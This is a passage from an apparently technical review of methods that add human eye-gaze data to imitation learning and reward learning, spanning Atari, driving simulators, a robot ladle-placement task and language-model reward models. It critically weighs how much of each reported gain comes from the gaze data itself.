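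### Recordings that give players time to look

Several of these experiments use the same recordings, which Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2020) published as *Atari-HEAD*. The dataset contains about 117 hours of play by four amateurs across 20 games, with nearly 8 million actions and 329 million gaze samples. The eye tracker took 1,000 samples a second, and its average error was 0.4 degrees on a screen about 45 degrees wide.

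Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second. In Atari-HEAD, the game stops after every frame until the player presses a key, and a player who holds a key down gets 20 frames a second. This is partly to match each action to the image that prompted it. People take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so at full speed the recording pairs each action with an image that appeared well after the one the player was reacting to. In an example from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the player moved the paddle 17 frames late, so a learner trained on the recording would have learned to move left once the ball was already lost.

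The pauses also reduce errors from objects that players fail to notice. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues give an example from full-speed play of Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The player was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken before the player could look at it and respond. With pauses, players can look around before they act. In Frostbite, a player took a single fixation and 217 milliseconds on one simple position, but a series of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds on a complicated one.

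In eight of the games, the players' scores were comparable to world records or better. But because the recordings were designed to stop players from overlooking things, they are poorly suited to studying what demonstrators overlook. They also differ from driving, where the driver can't pause the traffic. *Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) presents GRIL, a learner for real-time tasks that predicts the person's gaze and action together. Its developers did not compare it directly with AGIL, an earlier Atari method, because AGIL depended on games that pause.

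### How gaze enters training

In *AGIL* (Attention Guided Imitation Learning), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) first trained a network to predict where a player would look, using the last four frames and the motion between them. The system uses predicted gaze because no human is watching the screen when the machine plays alone. They then trained a second network, with two channels, to choose actions. One channel takes the current frame, and the other takes the same frame multiplied, pixel by pixel, by the predicted gaze map, which darkens everything away from the predicted gaze. The network averages the two channels to select an action.

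In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among enemies that look identical. If there is one enemy to the left and another above, the image alone doesn't show why the player moved left in one case and up in another. Gaze shows which enemy the player was dealing with. Adding the gaze map raised the share of actions the network predicted correctly from 46 to 62 percent. In Freeway, where the network already predicted 97 percent correctly, the gaze map made no real difference. The Seaquest example supports reading gaze as a sign of the player's current goal, but it gives no evidence that the player had overlooked the other enemy.

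*Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses gaze to control *dropout*, a common training technique that randomly switches off units so that a network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Units at the spot where the driver looked stay on, and units far from it switch off up to 70 percent of the time. The researchers recorded people driving in a highway simulator. On tracks that were not in the training data, the network's steering error was 28 percent lower than with ordinary dropout when it used recorded gaze, and 24 percent lower when it used predicted gaze. On familiar tracks, all versions did about equally well.

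Saran and Short (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, instead add a term to the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let gᵢⱼ be the gaze map's value at position (i, j). Let fᵢⱼ be the strength of the network's response there, measured at its last convolutional layer, where the units are still laid out like the image. Both maps add up to one. The coverage-based gaze loss, or CGL, is

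CGL = Σᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ × log(gᵢⱼ / fᵢⱼ)

with a tiny constant added to both values so that neither can be zero in the fraction. For behavior cloning, the complete loss for each recorded image and action is

(1 − α) × (−log P(a | s)) + α × CGL

where P(a | s) is the probability the learner gives to the player's action, and α sets how much the gaze counts.

CGL multiplies each position's term by its gaze value, so a position where nobody looked adds nothing directly to the loss, however strongly the network responds there. A strong response there can still raise the loss indirectly, because the responses add up to one and it can leave a smaller share for the positions where the player looked. Suppose the player looks only at the ball. If half of the network's response is at the ball, the loss is log 2, or about 0.7. If only a tenth is, the loss is about 2.3, whether the rest is at the paddle or the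 wall.

Saran and Short were lenient because they found that a program that had learned to play Breakout well by trial and error relied on more of the screen than people looked at. People can also act on things they remember or attend to without looking. Looking at a region is therefore good evidence that it matters, but not looking at it is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, make a stronger assumption. They recorded seven people driving in virtual reality in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, and got about 70 minutes of usable data. For each moment, they make one copy of the camera images with a blur over the places where the driver had looked during a 15-second window, and another with a blur over everything else. Let D₁ be the change in the network's internal description of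 the scene when the fixated places are blurred, and D₂ the change when the rest is blurred. The added loss is

max(D₂ − D₁ + m, 0)

which falls to zero once D₁ exceeds D₂ by a margin m. This trains the network to depend more on what the driver looked at than on the rest. The reasoning is that regions outside the gaze contain nothing that would change the driver's decision, which peripheral vision alone makes doubtful.

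GABRIL, the 2025 method, trains the network to match the gaze map most closely. Its added loss is the average squared difference between the network's map of responses and the gaze map, so a strong response where nobody looked increases the loss. Banayeeanzade and colleagues build each gaze map from several frames before and after the current one, with wider and weaker bumps for the more distant frames. They include later frames because people's eyes tend to land on objects that are about to matter. That is sensible for training, but the map is no longer a record of what the player had looked at before acting.

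| Method | What happens to regions the demonstrator did not look at | Does it need a gaze map when the learner acts? |
|---|---|---|
| AGIL | Dark in one input, intact in the other | Yes, a predicted one |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | Their units switch off more often | Yes, a predicted one |
| CGL | No penalty of their own | No |
| Blur contrast (Biswas and colleagues) | The network learns to depend on them less than on fixated regions | No |
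| GABRIL | A strong response there increases the loss | No |

These differences matter when the demonstrator has missed something. Suppose a pedestrian's shoe is visible under the van and the driver never looks at it. Both the blur contrast and GABRIL would push the learner to respond less to that part of the image, so it could learn to overlook the shoe too. CGL would do this less directly. None of the methods uses the missing look as a reason to doubt that her action was good.

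### How much of the gain comes from gaze

The scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and played far worse than people. On the Atari-HEAD recordings, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues found that AGIL beat plain cloning in 19 of 20 games, by 115 percent on average. The median gain was about 52 percent. Much of the average came from Breakout, where the score rose from 1.3 to 16.1, while the human players averaged 440.

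Saran and Short report that with only 15 minutes of play per game, CGL raised the clone's score by 95.1 percent on average and improved it in 19 of 20 games. One game again has a large influence on the average. In Montezuma's Revenge the score went from 100 to 1,200, and the average gain over the other 19 games was about 42 percent. With 300 minutes of play, CGL improved all 20 games, by 86.2 percent on average.

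A method that uses gaze can score higher for reasons unrelated to gaze. AGIL's second channel, for example, makes the network larger. To measure the effect of size, Saran and Short fed the ordinary frame into both channels and gave the network no gaze data.

| Average gain over plain cloning | 15 minutes of play | 300 minutes of play |
|---|---|---|
| Two channels, no gaze | 1.0% | 28.4% |
| AGIL | 10.1% | 52.3% |
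| CGL | 95.1% | 86.2% |

With the larger dataset, the network without gaze recovered about 54 percent of AGIL's average gain, or about 19 percent if Montezuma's Revenge is left out. This control does not test another possible advantage of AGIL. Its gaze predictor takes four frames as input while its action network takes only one, so the predicted map could give the action network information about motion, such as which way a ball is traveling. CGL doesn't have this advantage when the learner plays, because it uses no gaze map then.

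Motion also matters for CGL, since people look at things that move. Saran and Short replaced the gaze maps with maps of what had changed over the last four frames. They tested both on a harder version of cloning, in which the learner gets the demonstrator's images but has to infer the actions. With 15 minutes of play, motion maps raised the average score by 134 percent and gaze maps by 161 percent. With 300 minutes, the gains were 213 and 344 percent.

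The large apparent advantage for gaze in the second comparison depends on a single game, Centipede, where gaze maps raised the score from 184 to 8,391. In the other 16 games where both gains can be calculated, the average gain was about 108 percent for both motion and gaze. In Ms. Pac-Man and Name This Game, the two versions got identical scores with no variation between episodes, which suggests that both were repeating some fixed behavior. These results are weak evidence that gaze adds much beyond motion, at least in that version of cloning.

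In highway driving, people mostly look at the middle of the scene, so Chen and colleagues also tried their dropout method with a fixed blob at the center of the image in place of gaze. On unfamiliar tracks, recorded and predicted gaze both gave lower steering errors than the blob, which suggests that gaze added information beyond drivers' tendency to look at the center. Recorded gaze also made the learner's steering predictions more consistent, with a variance of 2.2 square degrees, compared with 3.9 for the blob and 4.4 for ordinary dropout.

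The size of the gain also depends heavily on who runs the experiment. Banayeeanzade and colleagues reran the earlier methods on their own Atari recordings and found average gains over plain cloning of 3.5 percent for AGIL, 1.4 percent for CGL and 1.3 percent for the blur contrast. They made new recordings partly because plain cloning did poorly on Atari-HEAD. A weak clone leaves more room for improvement, which may explain some of the difference in gains. In Seaquest, for instance, the plain clone scored 506 on the new recordings, compared with 176 in Saran and Short's experiment with 300 minutes of play.

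### Printing the previous action on the screen

Higher scores alone don't show that gaze reduces causal confusion. Saran and Short tested this more directly by printing a label for the player's previous action on the recorded images and retraining the learners. Players often repeat an action for many frames, so a learner can predict most actions by copying the label. A learner that does this plays badly on its own because it keeps repeating its previous action instead of responding to the game.

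The trap reduced the plain clone's score by 47.8 percent on average, compared with 34.0 percent with CGL. The difference is in the expected direction, but the results for individual games are less convincing. The learner with gaze lost a smaller share of its score in 11 games and a larger share in eight, and both learners lost their entire score in Montezuma's Revenge. More than half of the average difference comes from the racing game Enduro, where the score with CGL rose from 4.2 to 8.3 after the researchers added the label, while human players average 336. Without Enduro, the average loss is about 47 percent for the plain clone and 41 percent with CGL.

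Saran and Short also report that the learner with gaze scored 571 percent higher than the one without it when both trained on the labeled images. Most of this comes from the game Hero, where the learner without gaze fell to 110 points and the learner with gaze scored 10,038. In the other games where a percentage could be calculated, the learner with gaze scored about 100 percent higher on average. That is still a large difference, and some of it existed before the label was added to the images.

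The test also favors gaze in a way that a real road would not. The researchers added the labels after the recordings were made, so the players could not have looked at them. A driver can see her dashboard, and if she glances at it to check her speed just before braking, the gaze map will highlight the region that contains the misleading light.

### The proof behind GABRIL

Banayeeanzade and colleagues argue formally that gaze should protect a learner against confusion. They divide what produces an image into causal factors s, such as the traffic light's state, and confounders t, such as a dashboard light. A policy is *robust* if changing t with s fixed never changes the distribution of its actions.

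Their proposition rests on two assumptions. One is that the demonstrator's gaze g does not respond to the confounders:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

where "do" means that someone sets the factors to those values instead of merely observing them. The other is that the gaze map can be calculated from the network's internal description of the image by an *invertible* function φ, which means that the calculation also works backward.

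If ψ is the internal description and g = φ(ψ), then ψ = φ⁻¹(g). The learner chooses its action based on ψ, so the action depends only on g. Because g does not change with the confounders, neither does the action.

The invertibility assumption is very strong, because it means the gaze map contains everything the learner uses. A gaze map can show that a driver looked at a traffic light, but not what color the light was. Unless drivers move their eyes differently for red and green, a learner that satisfied the assumption could not tell when to stop.

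Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that neither assumption holds reliably in practice. Confounders can distract experts, and φ will not be invertible because a useful network has to encode more than the gaze map. They also point out that robustness alone isn't enough, since a learner that always takes the same action is perfectly robust. The proposition inspired the method but does not guarantee that it works, so the case for GABRIL depends on its scores.

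For those experiments, the researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. The driving data consist of 20 demonstrations of each of 10 tasks. The paper's abstract says that GABRIL's improvement over cloning was about 179 percent more than that of other methods in Atari, and 76 percent more in driving. These percentages compare improvements with improvements. If one method raises a score from 100 to 105 and another raises it from 100 to 113, the second improvement is 160 percent larger, but the final score is less than 8 percent higher. The game scores are easier to interpret:

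| Game | Plain clone | GABRIL | Plain clone, previous action shown | GABRIL, previous action shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 506 | 675 | 406 | 568 |
| Demon Attack | 734 | 1,123 | 263 | 437 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 9,306 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,959 | 1,995 | 1,435 | 1,637 |
| Enduro | 319 | 315 | 291 | 307 |
| Road Runner | 13,118 | 12,759 | 9,177 | 9,166 |

Across 15 games, GABRIL scored 13 percent higher than the plain clone on average, and 27 percent higher when an indicator in the images showed the previous action. It beat the clone in 12 games without the indicator and in 14 with it. Adding the indicator lowered the clone's score by about 30 percent on average and GABRIL's by about 22 percent. This is better evidence than the earlier test with CGL, because GABRIL's advantage grew when the images included this potential source of confusion, and because the researchers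 trained each learner eight times.

OREO, which uses no gaze and hides whole objects at random during training, also averaged a 13 percent gain in the ordinary games. Its gain was only 11 percent when the images showed the previous action, so gaze seems to be most useful when the image contains an obvious distraction. Combining GABRIL with OREO raised the average gains to 22 percent in the ordinary games and 29 percent when the images showed the previous action.

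GABRIL is not meant to deal with confusion that comes from the order of events. A learner that sees several past frames can often work out its own previous action and repeat it, even if the screen doesn't show that action. Researchers call this the *copycat problem*. A map of important places in the image doesn't stop a learner from working out its previous action from those same places.

### Maps made without the demonstrator's eyes

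If gaze helps because it marks the important parts of an image, other ways of marking them should help too. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, in *AutoFocus-IL* (2026), describe one alternative, ViSaRL, in which annotators mark by hand the regions of a demonstration that matter for the task. They consider this labeling slow, expensive and prone to error. The marks are also weak evidence of what the driver saw, since an annotator will mark the shoe under the van whether or not the driver noticed it.

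A good map can also fail to help if it is fed into the network in an unsuitable way. ViSaRL attaches the map to the image as an extra layer. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues did this with gaze maps, the learner averaged 12 percent below the plain clone in the ordinary Atari games. A low score is therefore poor evidence that gaze contained nothing useful.

Biswas and colleagues tried replacing human gaze with a simple program. It picks an object in the scene, usually the most important one on a fixed list that begins with the vehicle ahead, pedestrians and stop signs. It then keeps its artificial gaze there for a while before moving on. The researchers started with an existing driving program that scored 7.01 out of 100 on a set of simulated routes. Biswas and colleagues report these results after further training:

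| Further training | Driving score | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human driving added, no gaze | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human driving added, with human gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Automated driving with artificial gaze | 10.76 | 0.13 |

The last column shows how closely the regions that influenced the program matched the regions people looked at, with 1 meaning they were identical. Artificial gaze produced the best score, but the match to human gaze was no closer than before the extra training. So a map can improve driving without resembling where people look, although the comparison isn't completely clean because the demonstrations that came with artificial gaze were also different.

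AutoFocus-IL extends this idea with a *vision-language model*, a program that can answer questions about images. The model processes sampled frames from a demonstration, summarizes the task and lists the objects that might matter. Other software finds and tracks these objects. The vision-language model then takes an image, the demonstrator's action and the list of visible objects, and selects those that were important for that action. The system turns their positions into a map, and training penalizes strong network responses outside the marked regions.

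Gong and colleagues compared this approach with gaze-based methods on GABRIL's own driving recordings. In half of the tests, they added icons to the images showing the previous action. The scores are out of 100:

| Learner | Familiar routes | New routes | Familiar routes, icons added | New routes, icons added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 47.8 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GRIL (gaze) | 50.1 | 21.9 | 44.3 | 16.6 |
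| AGIL (gaze) | 53.9 | 28.7 | 33.9 | 21.9 |
| GABRIL (gaze) | 55.2 | 19.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| AutoFocus-IL (no gaze) | 62.4 | 30.2 | 44.7 | 26.8 |

AutoFocus-IL scored highest in all four tests. Each of its scores is an average over 20 drives, with a standard error of about 3 to 4 points, so its leads of 1.5 points over AGIL and 0.4 over GRIL could easily be chance. Its larger lead on familiar routes is more persuasive. AutoFocus-IL and GABRIL also use different losses, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of map quality. When Gong and colleagues built each map from a single frame instead of several recent ones, AutoFocus-IL's average over the four tests fell from 41 to 28, below GABRIL's 34. The results show at least that a learner can get the benefits researchers had attributed to gaze without a recording of the demonstrator's eyes.

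### What a higher score is evidence of

A higher score shows that the learner got useful information about which features matter. In some experiments, recorded gaze supplied that information better than a fixed blob or a motion map. But a higher score doesn't show that the gaze record captured what the demonstrator perceived, because maps with no information about the demonstrator's perception can also raise the score.

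The choice of demonstrations makes mistakes of perception even harder to study. Atari-HEAD gives players time to find every object. For GABRIL, Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded episodes in which the person was distracted or performed poorly, and kept only drives that finished without a collision. These choices are good for training a capable learner, but they also remove many of the cases in which someone failed to notice something important, which is when a learner most needs information about what the person saw.

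Even if the researchers had kept those cases, the driving score would not measure whether the learner interpreted them correctly. A learner that brakes for a pedestrian gets the same score whether it has inferred that the driver didn't care about the pedestrian or didn't see him.

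## Reward-learning experiments that add gaze

Few researchers have used gaze to infer a reward. In its review of robot-arm research, *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* cites four studies that used gaze for imitation and one for reward learning. Saran and colleagues used gaze in a reward-learning experiment with the same eye-tracking glasses and participants as in their pasta-pouring task.

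### A ladle between a bowl and a plate

The participants had to put a green ladle on a table that held a yellow bowl, a red plate and two cups. One instruction was to place it to the right of the bowl, and the other was to the left of the plate. The bowl was to the left of the plate with a gap between them, so both instructions led to the same spot. Someone who saw only where the ladle went couldn't tell which instruction the participant was following.

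Each of the 16 people with usable data followed both instructions in two kinds of demonstration. In video demonstrations they placed the ladle by hand in front of the robot's camera, and in hand-guided demonstrations they moved the robot's arm while it held the ladle. On average, people looked longer at the object named in the instruction. The difference was statistically significant in the video demonstrations. In the hand-guided ones, it was significant for novices but not for experts.

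Saran and colleagues then gave these looking times to a learner that used *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*. This is the inference described at the start of the report, with a specific rule for how likely each action is:

P(a | s, R) = e^(c × Q(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(c × Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person would collect under R by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The number c expresses how reliably the person picks the best action. If one spot is worth 1 and the only alternative is worth 0, the person picks the better spot 73 percent of the time when c is 1 and 99 percent of the time when c is 5. Because there are infinitely many possible rewards, the program samples them at random, favoring probable ones, and then uses the most probable one.

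The candidate rewards are sums of smooth bumps, or *kernels*, placed around the objects:

R(x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ × exp(−‖x − cᵢⱼ‖² / σᵢ²)

Here x is the ladle's position, cᵢⱼ is the center of bump j around object i, σᵢ sets the bump's width and wᵢⱼ is its weight. Each object has one bump at its center and four around it. For "right of the bowl", the researchers defined the true reward as a weight of 0.5 on each of the two bumps to the bowl's right and zero on all the others. A reward with its weight to the left of the plate also peaks in the gap between the bowl and the plate. More examples of the ladle in the gap can't distinguish the two rewards, but the rewards peak in different places once the bowl and the plate are farther apart.

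### The term that brings in gaze

To break the tie, Saran and colleagues multiply the probability of the demonstrations by a term that depends on gaze. Let fᵢ be the time the person spent looking at object i, and let wᵢ be the sum of that object's five weights. The paper prints the term as

P(R | G) = −Σᵢⱼ Iᵢⱼ × fᵢ / fⱼ

where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the person looked longer at object i than at object j but the reward gives i less weight, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone looks at the bowl for 3 seconds and the plate for 1 second. A reward that gives the plate more weight gets −3, and a reward that gives the bowl more weight gets 0.

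The printed term can't be a probability, because it is never positive. If the learner multiplied by it, every reward with the right ranking would get a probability of zero, regardless of how well it fitted the demonstrations. The formula makes more sense as a penalty on the logarithm of the probability. In that case, a term of −3 multiplies a reward's probability by e^−3, or about 0.05.

This penalty starts abruptly because it equals the longer looking time divided by the shorter one, which is always more than 1 when the penalty applies. If the person looked at the bowl for 1.01 seconds and the plate for 1 second, a reward with the opposite ranking would lose almost two thirds of its probability. A small error in the eye tracker could then switch which ranking is penalized.

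The gaze term favors one object over another but does not indicate which side of the object matters. The learner has to infer that from the ladle's position.

### How much gaze helped

The researchers tested each inferred reward on 100 simulated layouts with the bowl and plate in different places. The *policy loss* is how much true reward the robot misses by putting the ladle where the inferred reward is highest instead of where the true reward is highest.

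| Demonstrations | Bowl, no gaze | Bowl, with gaze | Plate, no gaze | Plate, with gaze | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 video | 0.678 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 67.4% |
| 5 hand-guided | 0.619 | 0.329 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 53.7% |
| 1 video | 0.486 | 0.098 | 0.184 | 0.120 | 57.3% |
| 1 hand-guided | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.666 | 0.225 | 53.6% |

Gaze lowered the loss in all eight comparisons. The last column averages the percentage improvements for the two objects, though the improvement differed greatly between them. With five video demonstrations, the loss fell by 93 percent for the bowl and 42 percent for the plate.

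Without gaze, the learner did well for one object and badly for the other, as expected if it can't distinguish the instructions and settles on one object for both. It did well for the plate with five video demonstrations and for the bowl with one hand-guided demonstration. Adding the losses for the two objects removes most of the effect of which object it settled on. Without gaze, the sum is between 0.67 and 0.74 in every row. With gaze, it is 0.07 for five video demonstrations and between 0.22 and 0.36 in the other rows.

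Gaze helped the learner find the right object, most of all with video demonstrations. The hand-guided demonstrations were probably less useful because people kept glancing at the gripper. The table has no margins of error and each row is based on at most five demonstrations, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

A robot that learns to pour pasta would need a separate goal for each step, so Saran and colleagues also tested whether gaze helps software identify the current step. Adding gaze raised one network's accuracy on video demonstrations from 82.4 to 88.9 percent. In the other three comparisons, it raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

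### What the ladle task assumes

Gaze breaks the tie in this experiment because the researchers assumed that people look longer at objects that matter more to their reward. Their data support this for a bowl and a plate, but the assumption can fail when people watch something in order to avoid it. If someone watched a lit candle while keeping the ladle away from it, the correct reward would have negative weights around the candle, and the printed formula would penalize that reward for ranking the most-watched object last. The paper's explanation refers to the magnitudes of the weights, and using magnitudes in the formula would avoid this problem because a large negative weight would then rank high.

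The experiment also couldn't test whether gaze helps when a demonstrator has missed something, because all the objects were in plain view and the participants had just heard which one mattered. Suppose a learner applied the same term to the driver, who looked at the van for 300 milliseconds and never at the pedestrian. The ratio of the two looking times would be infinite, so the formula would rule out every reward in which the pedestrian matters more than the van. Adding a small constant to avoid dividing by zero would still leave an enormous penalty on those rewards.

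The gaze term would therefore count her failure to see the pedestrian as strong evidence that she doesn't care about him, which is the mistake that gaze records are supposed to prevent. A learner that instead used gaze as evidence about her beliefs would assign a lower probability to her having known about the pedestrian, because she didn't look at him, and so would learn less from her decision to keep driving.

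### Learning a reward from ranked play

Saran, Short and colleagues, who developed CGL, also added gaze to a method that learns rewards for Atari games. *T-REX*, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, starts with recordings of play ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each moment of play, and training adjusts it so that better clips get higher totals. If clip i gets a total of rᵢ and clip j gets rⱼ, the network's probability that j is the better clip is

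P(j beats i) = e^rⱼ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ)

If the network's rewards total 2 for the first clip and 3 for the second, the probability that the second clip is better is 73 percent. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability given to the clip that really ranks higher. A separate program then learns to play by trial and error, using the network's reward instead of the game's score. It can play better than the people in the recordings because it maximizes a reward rather than copying their moves.

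To this loss the researchers add CGL, their penalty for a weak network response where the player looked. With α setting how much gaze counts, the new loss is

(1 − α) × (−log P) + α × (CGL summed over both clips)

The gaze maps came from a network that the researchers had trained on recordings of real players to predict gaze. The rankings came from the true game scores. The learner therefore had direct information about the reward before it used any gaze, and gaze mainly helped it work out which parts of the picture go with a high score.

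T-REX doesn't use the player's actions, so it is much less sensitive to what the player noticed. When the player in Freeway failed to see the pink car, a reward inferred from the key presses might have implied that the player didn't mind being hit. T-REX only requires that clips with more collisions score lower on average. This protection depends on a trustworthy ranking. A drive through a city has no official score, so a person would have to rank the clips, and the reward would then depend on what that person could see.

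### The scores with and without gaze

T-REX needs at least two demonstrations, so the smaller dataset contained 30 minutes of play per game. CGL improved the score in 15 of 20 games with this dataset, and also in 15 of 20 with 300 minutes. These are some of the scores:

| Game | T-REX, 30 min | With CGL, 30 min | T-REX, 300 min | With CGL, 300 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 46 | 387 | 53 | 438 |
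| Asterix | 5,023 | 66,445 | 15,232 | 17,073 |
| Demon Attack | 3,846 | 6,767 | 463 | 17,589 |
| Frostbite | 1 | 37 | 23 | 208 |
| Phoenix | 304 | 503 | 4,322 | 2,124 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 967 | 577 | 314 | 527 |
| Hero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The average improvement with 30 minutes was 390.4 percent, with a standard error of 203.5. Much of this comes from Frostbite, where a rise from 1 point to 37 counts as 3,567 percent. Without Frostbite, the average is about 177 percent. The median, with Frostbite included, is about 71 percent. These figures leave out four games in which plain T-REX scored zero and the version with CGL scored more, including Road Runner, where the version with CGL scored 2,660. With 300 minutes, the average was 373.6 percent, mostly because of Demon Attack, and the median was about 36 percent.

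Breakout is the most convincing case. The score rose about eightfold with both amounts of data, and 438 is almost the same as the human players' average of 440. Blurring parts of the image showed that the reward network depended on the ball only with CGL. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, the player's gaze was split between two places and the network picked up only one of them.

Some of the other differences may come from luck in training. Plain T-REX scored 3,846 in Demon Attack with 30 minutes of data but only 463 with ten times as much. The researchers averaged each score over 30 episodes, which reduces the effect of luck during play but not during training. They also tried nine values of α for CGL, a setting that plain T-REX doesn't have. They compared gaze with motion maps only in a form of cloning, so the T-REX results don't show whether motion maps would have worked as well.

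### Why a better score does not identify the reward

A game score depends on both the reward and how well the second program learns to play from it, so even the right reward can lead to a very low score. Saran, Short and colleagues list results for DQN, a program that trains on the game's real score. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million samples of play. A method that recovered that game's true reward exactly might also have scored 0.

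A wrong reward can also lead to a good score. Suppose a network learned to reward keeping the ball in play in Breakout but gave no value to breaking bricks. A program trained on that reward would score well in the normal game, because returning the ball usually breaks bricks. If half of the bricks were unbreakable, the program might bounce the ball off them forever. This change would reveal a difference between the learned reward and the correct one that can't be seen in the ordinary score.

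Saran and colleagues did something similar when they moved the bowl and the plate apart, so their test is better evidence about the reward than an Atari score, even though the task is much simpler. However, the test only distinguishes between rewards that lead to different placements in the 100 layouts.

Researchers can also compare rewards directly. Gleave and colleagues introduced a measure for this, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes potential shaping, the harmless ambiguity that adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it away on leaving. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes this step as

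C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random, and γ is the discount factor. The terms in the average contain any shaping with the opposite sign, so it cancels. The distance between two rewards is then

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two converted rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect the correlation, so differences in scale drop out too. The distance is 0 for rewards that are equivalent in these ways, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

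The pessimist and the optimist from the van example show how this differs from a driving score. The pessimist expects pedestrians more often and the optimist thinks hitting one is worse. These differences offset each other, so both brake on exactly the same evidence. Each makes a single decision, so γ is 0 and the conversion subtracts the average reward of the two actions in each situation.

| Situation and action | Pessimist's reward | Optimist's reward | Pessimist, converted | Optimist, converted |
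|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, brake | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Pedestrian, drive on | −2 | −11 | −0.5 | −5 |
| No pedestrian, brake | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| No pedestrian, drive on | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If all four rows count equally, the correlation is 0.77 and the distance is about 0.34. A learner that attributed the pessimist's reward and prior to the optimist could reproduce the driving perfectly, but the reward it inferred would still be about 0.34 away from the right one.

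Gleave and colleagues found that the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well a policy trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments. They also point out that a policy's high score doesn't guarantee that the reward it was trained on is accurate.

EPIC can include transitions that could never happen, such as a car crossing a city in one step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) warns that learned rewards for such transitions are often arbitrary and can distort the distance. EPIC also requires the true reward, which researchers have for an Atari game or a simulated table but not for a real driver. The ladle study came out in 2019, a year before EPIC. In the T-REX experiment, published at a conference in 2021, the researchers compared game scores rather than the rewards themselves.

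### Predicted gaze in language-model rewards

More recent work has added gaze to the rewards that developers use to train language models. Here, a judge reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. A *reward model* then learns to give the chosen answer a higher number, using the same comparison formula as T-REX. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), the reward model also receives gaze features for each piece of text, such as how long a reader would spend on it.

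The gaze data came from existing software that predicts reading times from text, not from the judges. The researchers gave the software the same question and answer that the reward model reads, so two judges who read an answer completely differently would get identical gaze features. The features can still help by supplying general knowledge about how people read, but they contain no evidence of what a particular judge noticed.

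Accuracy in this work means the share of answer pairs for which the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher, so guessing gives 50 percent. On the OASST1 dataset, accuracy was about 66 percent without gaze features and 67.6 to 71.5 percent with them. On HelpSteer2, it was about 54 percent without them and 56.0 to 62.4 percent with them. The test sets had only 416 and 364 pairs, respectively, so each figure is uncertain by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

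Some larger percentage gains in the paper are harder to interpret. One model's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 41.2 percent, which is worse than guessing, to 60.5 percent, a relative gain of 46.9 percent. The models with gaze features also had an extra trained network to process them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of gaze from the effect of the extra network.

In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to make the predicted gaze more realistic. People reading English take in about 3 to 4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14 to 15 to the right. The researchers therefore spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbors, with the distance in each direction learned during training.

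| Treatment of predicted reading time on OASST1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kept on the original word | 69.2% |
| Spread evenly over fixed neighbors | 70.2% |
| Fixed uneven spread, wider to the right | 71.5% |
| Learned spread, equal on both sides | 74.2% |
| Learned spread, separate for each side | 74.8% |

The version with a separate spread for each side did best, but it beat the equal spread by only 0.6 points, less than the variation between training runs. On HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 59.5 to 62.6 percent even though the learned spread was wider to the left, unlike that of human readers. Most of the gain seems to come from smoothing the numbers, and there is little evidence that modeling human attention realistically was necessary.

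Shuffling gaze records between examples is a more direct test of whether their content matters. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) describes this test for a model that answers questions about images. After the shuffle, the model's attention no longer matched where people looked, but its accuracy was 55.8 percent, compared to 55.9 percent with the correct gaze. This model didn't learn a reward, but the same test would be easy to run on one that does.

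Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, use predicted gaze to speed up training after the reward model is finished. One of their methods takes the reward R for a whole answer and divides it among the words, or parts of words, by predicted reading time:

rᵢ = R × e^tᵢ / Σⱼ e^tⱼ

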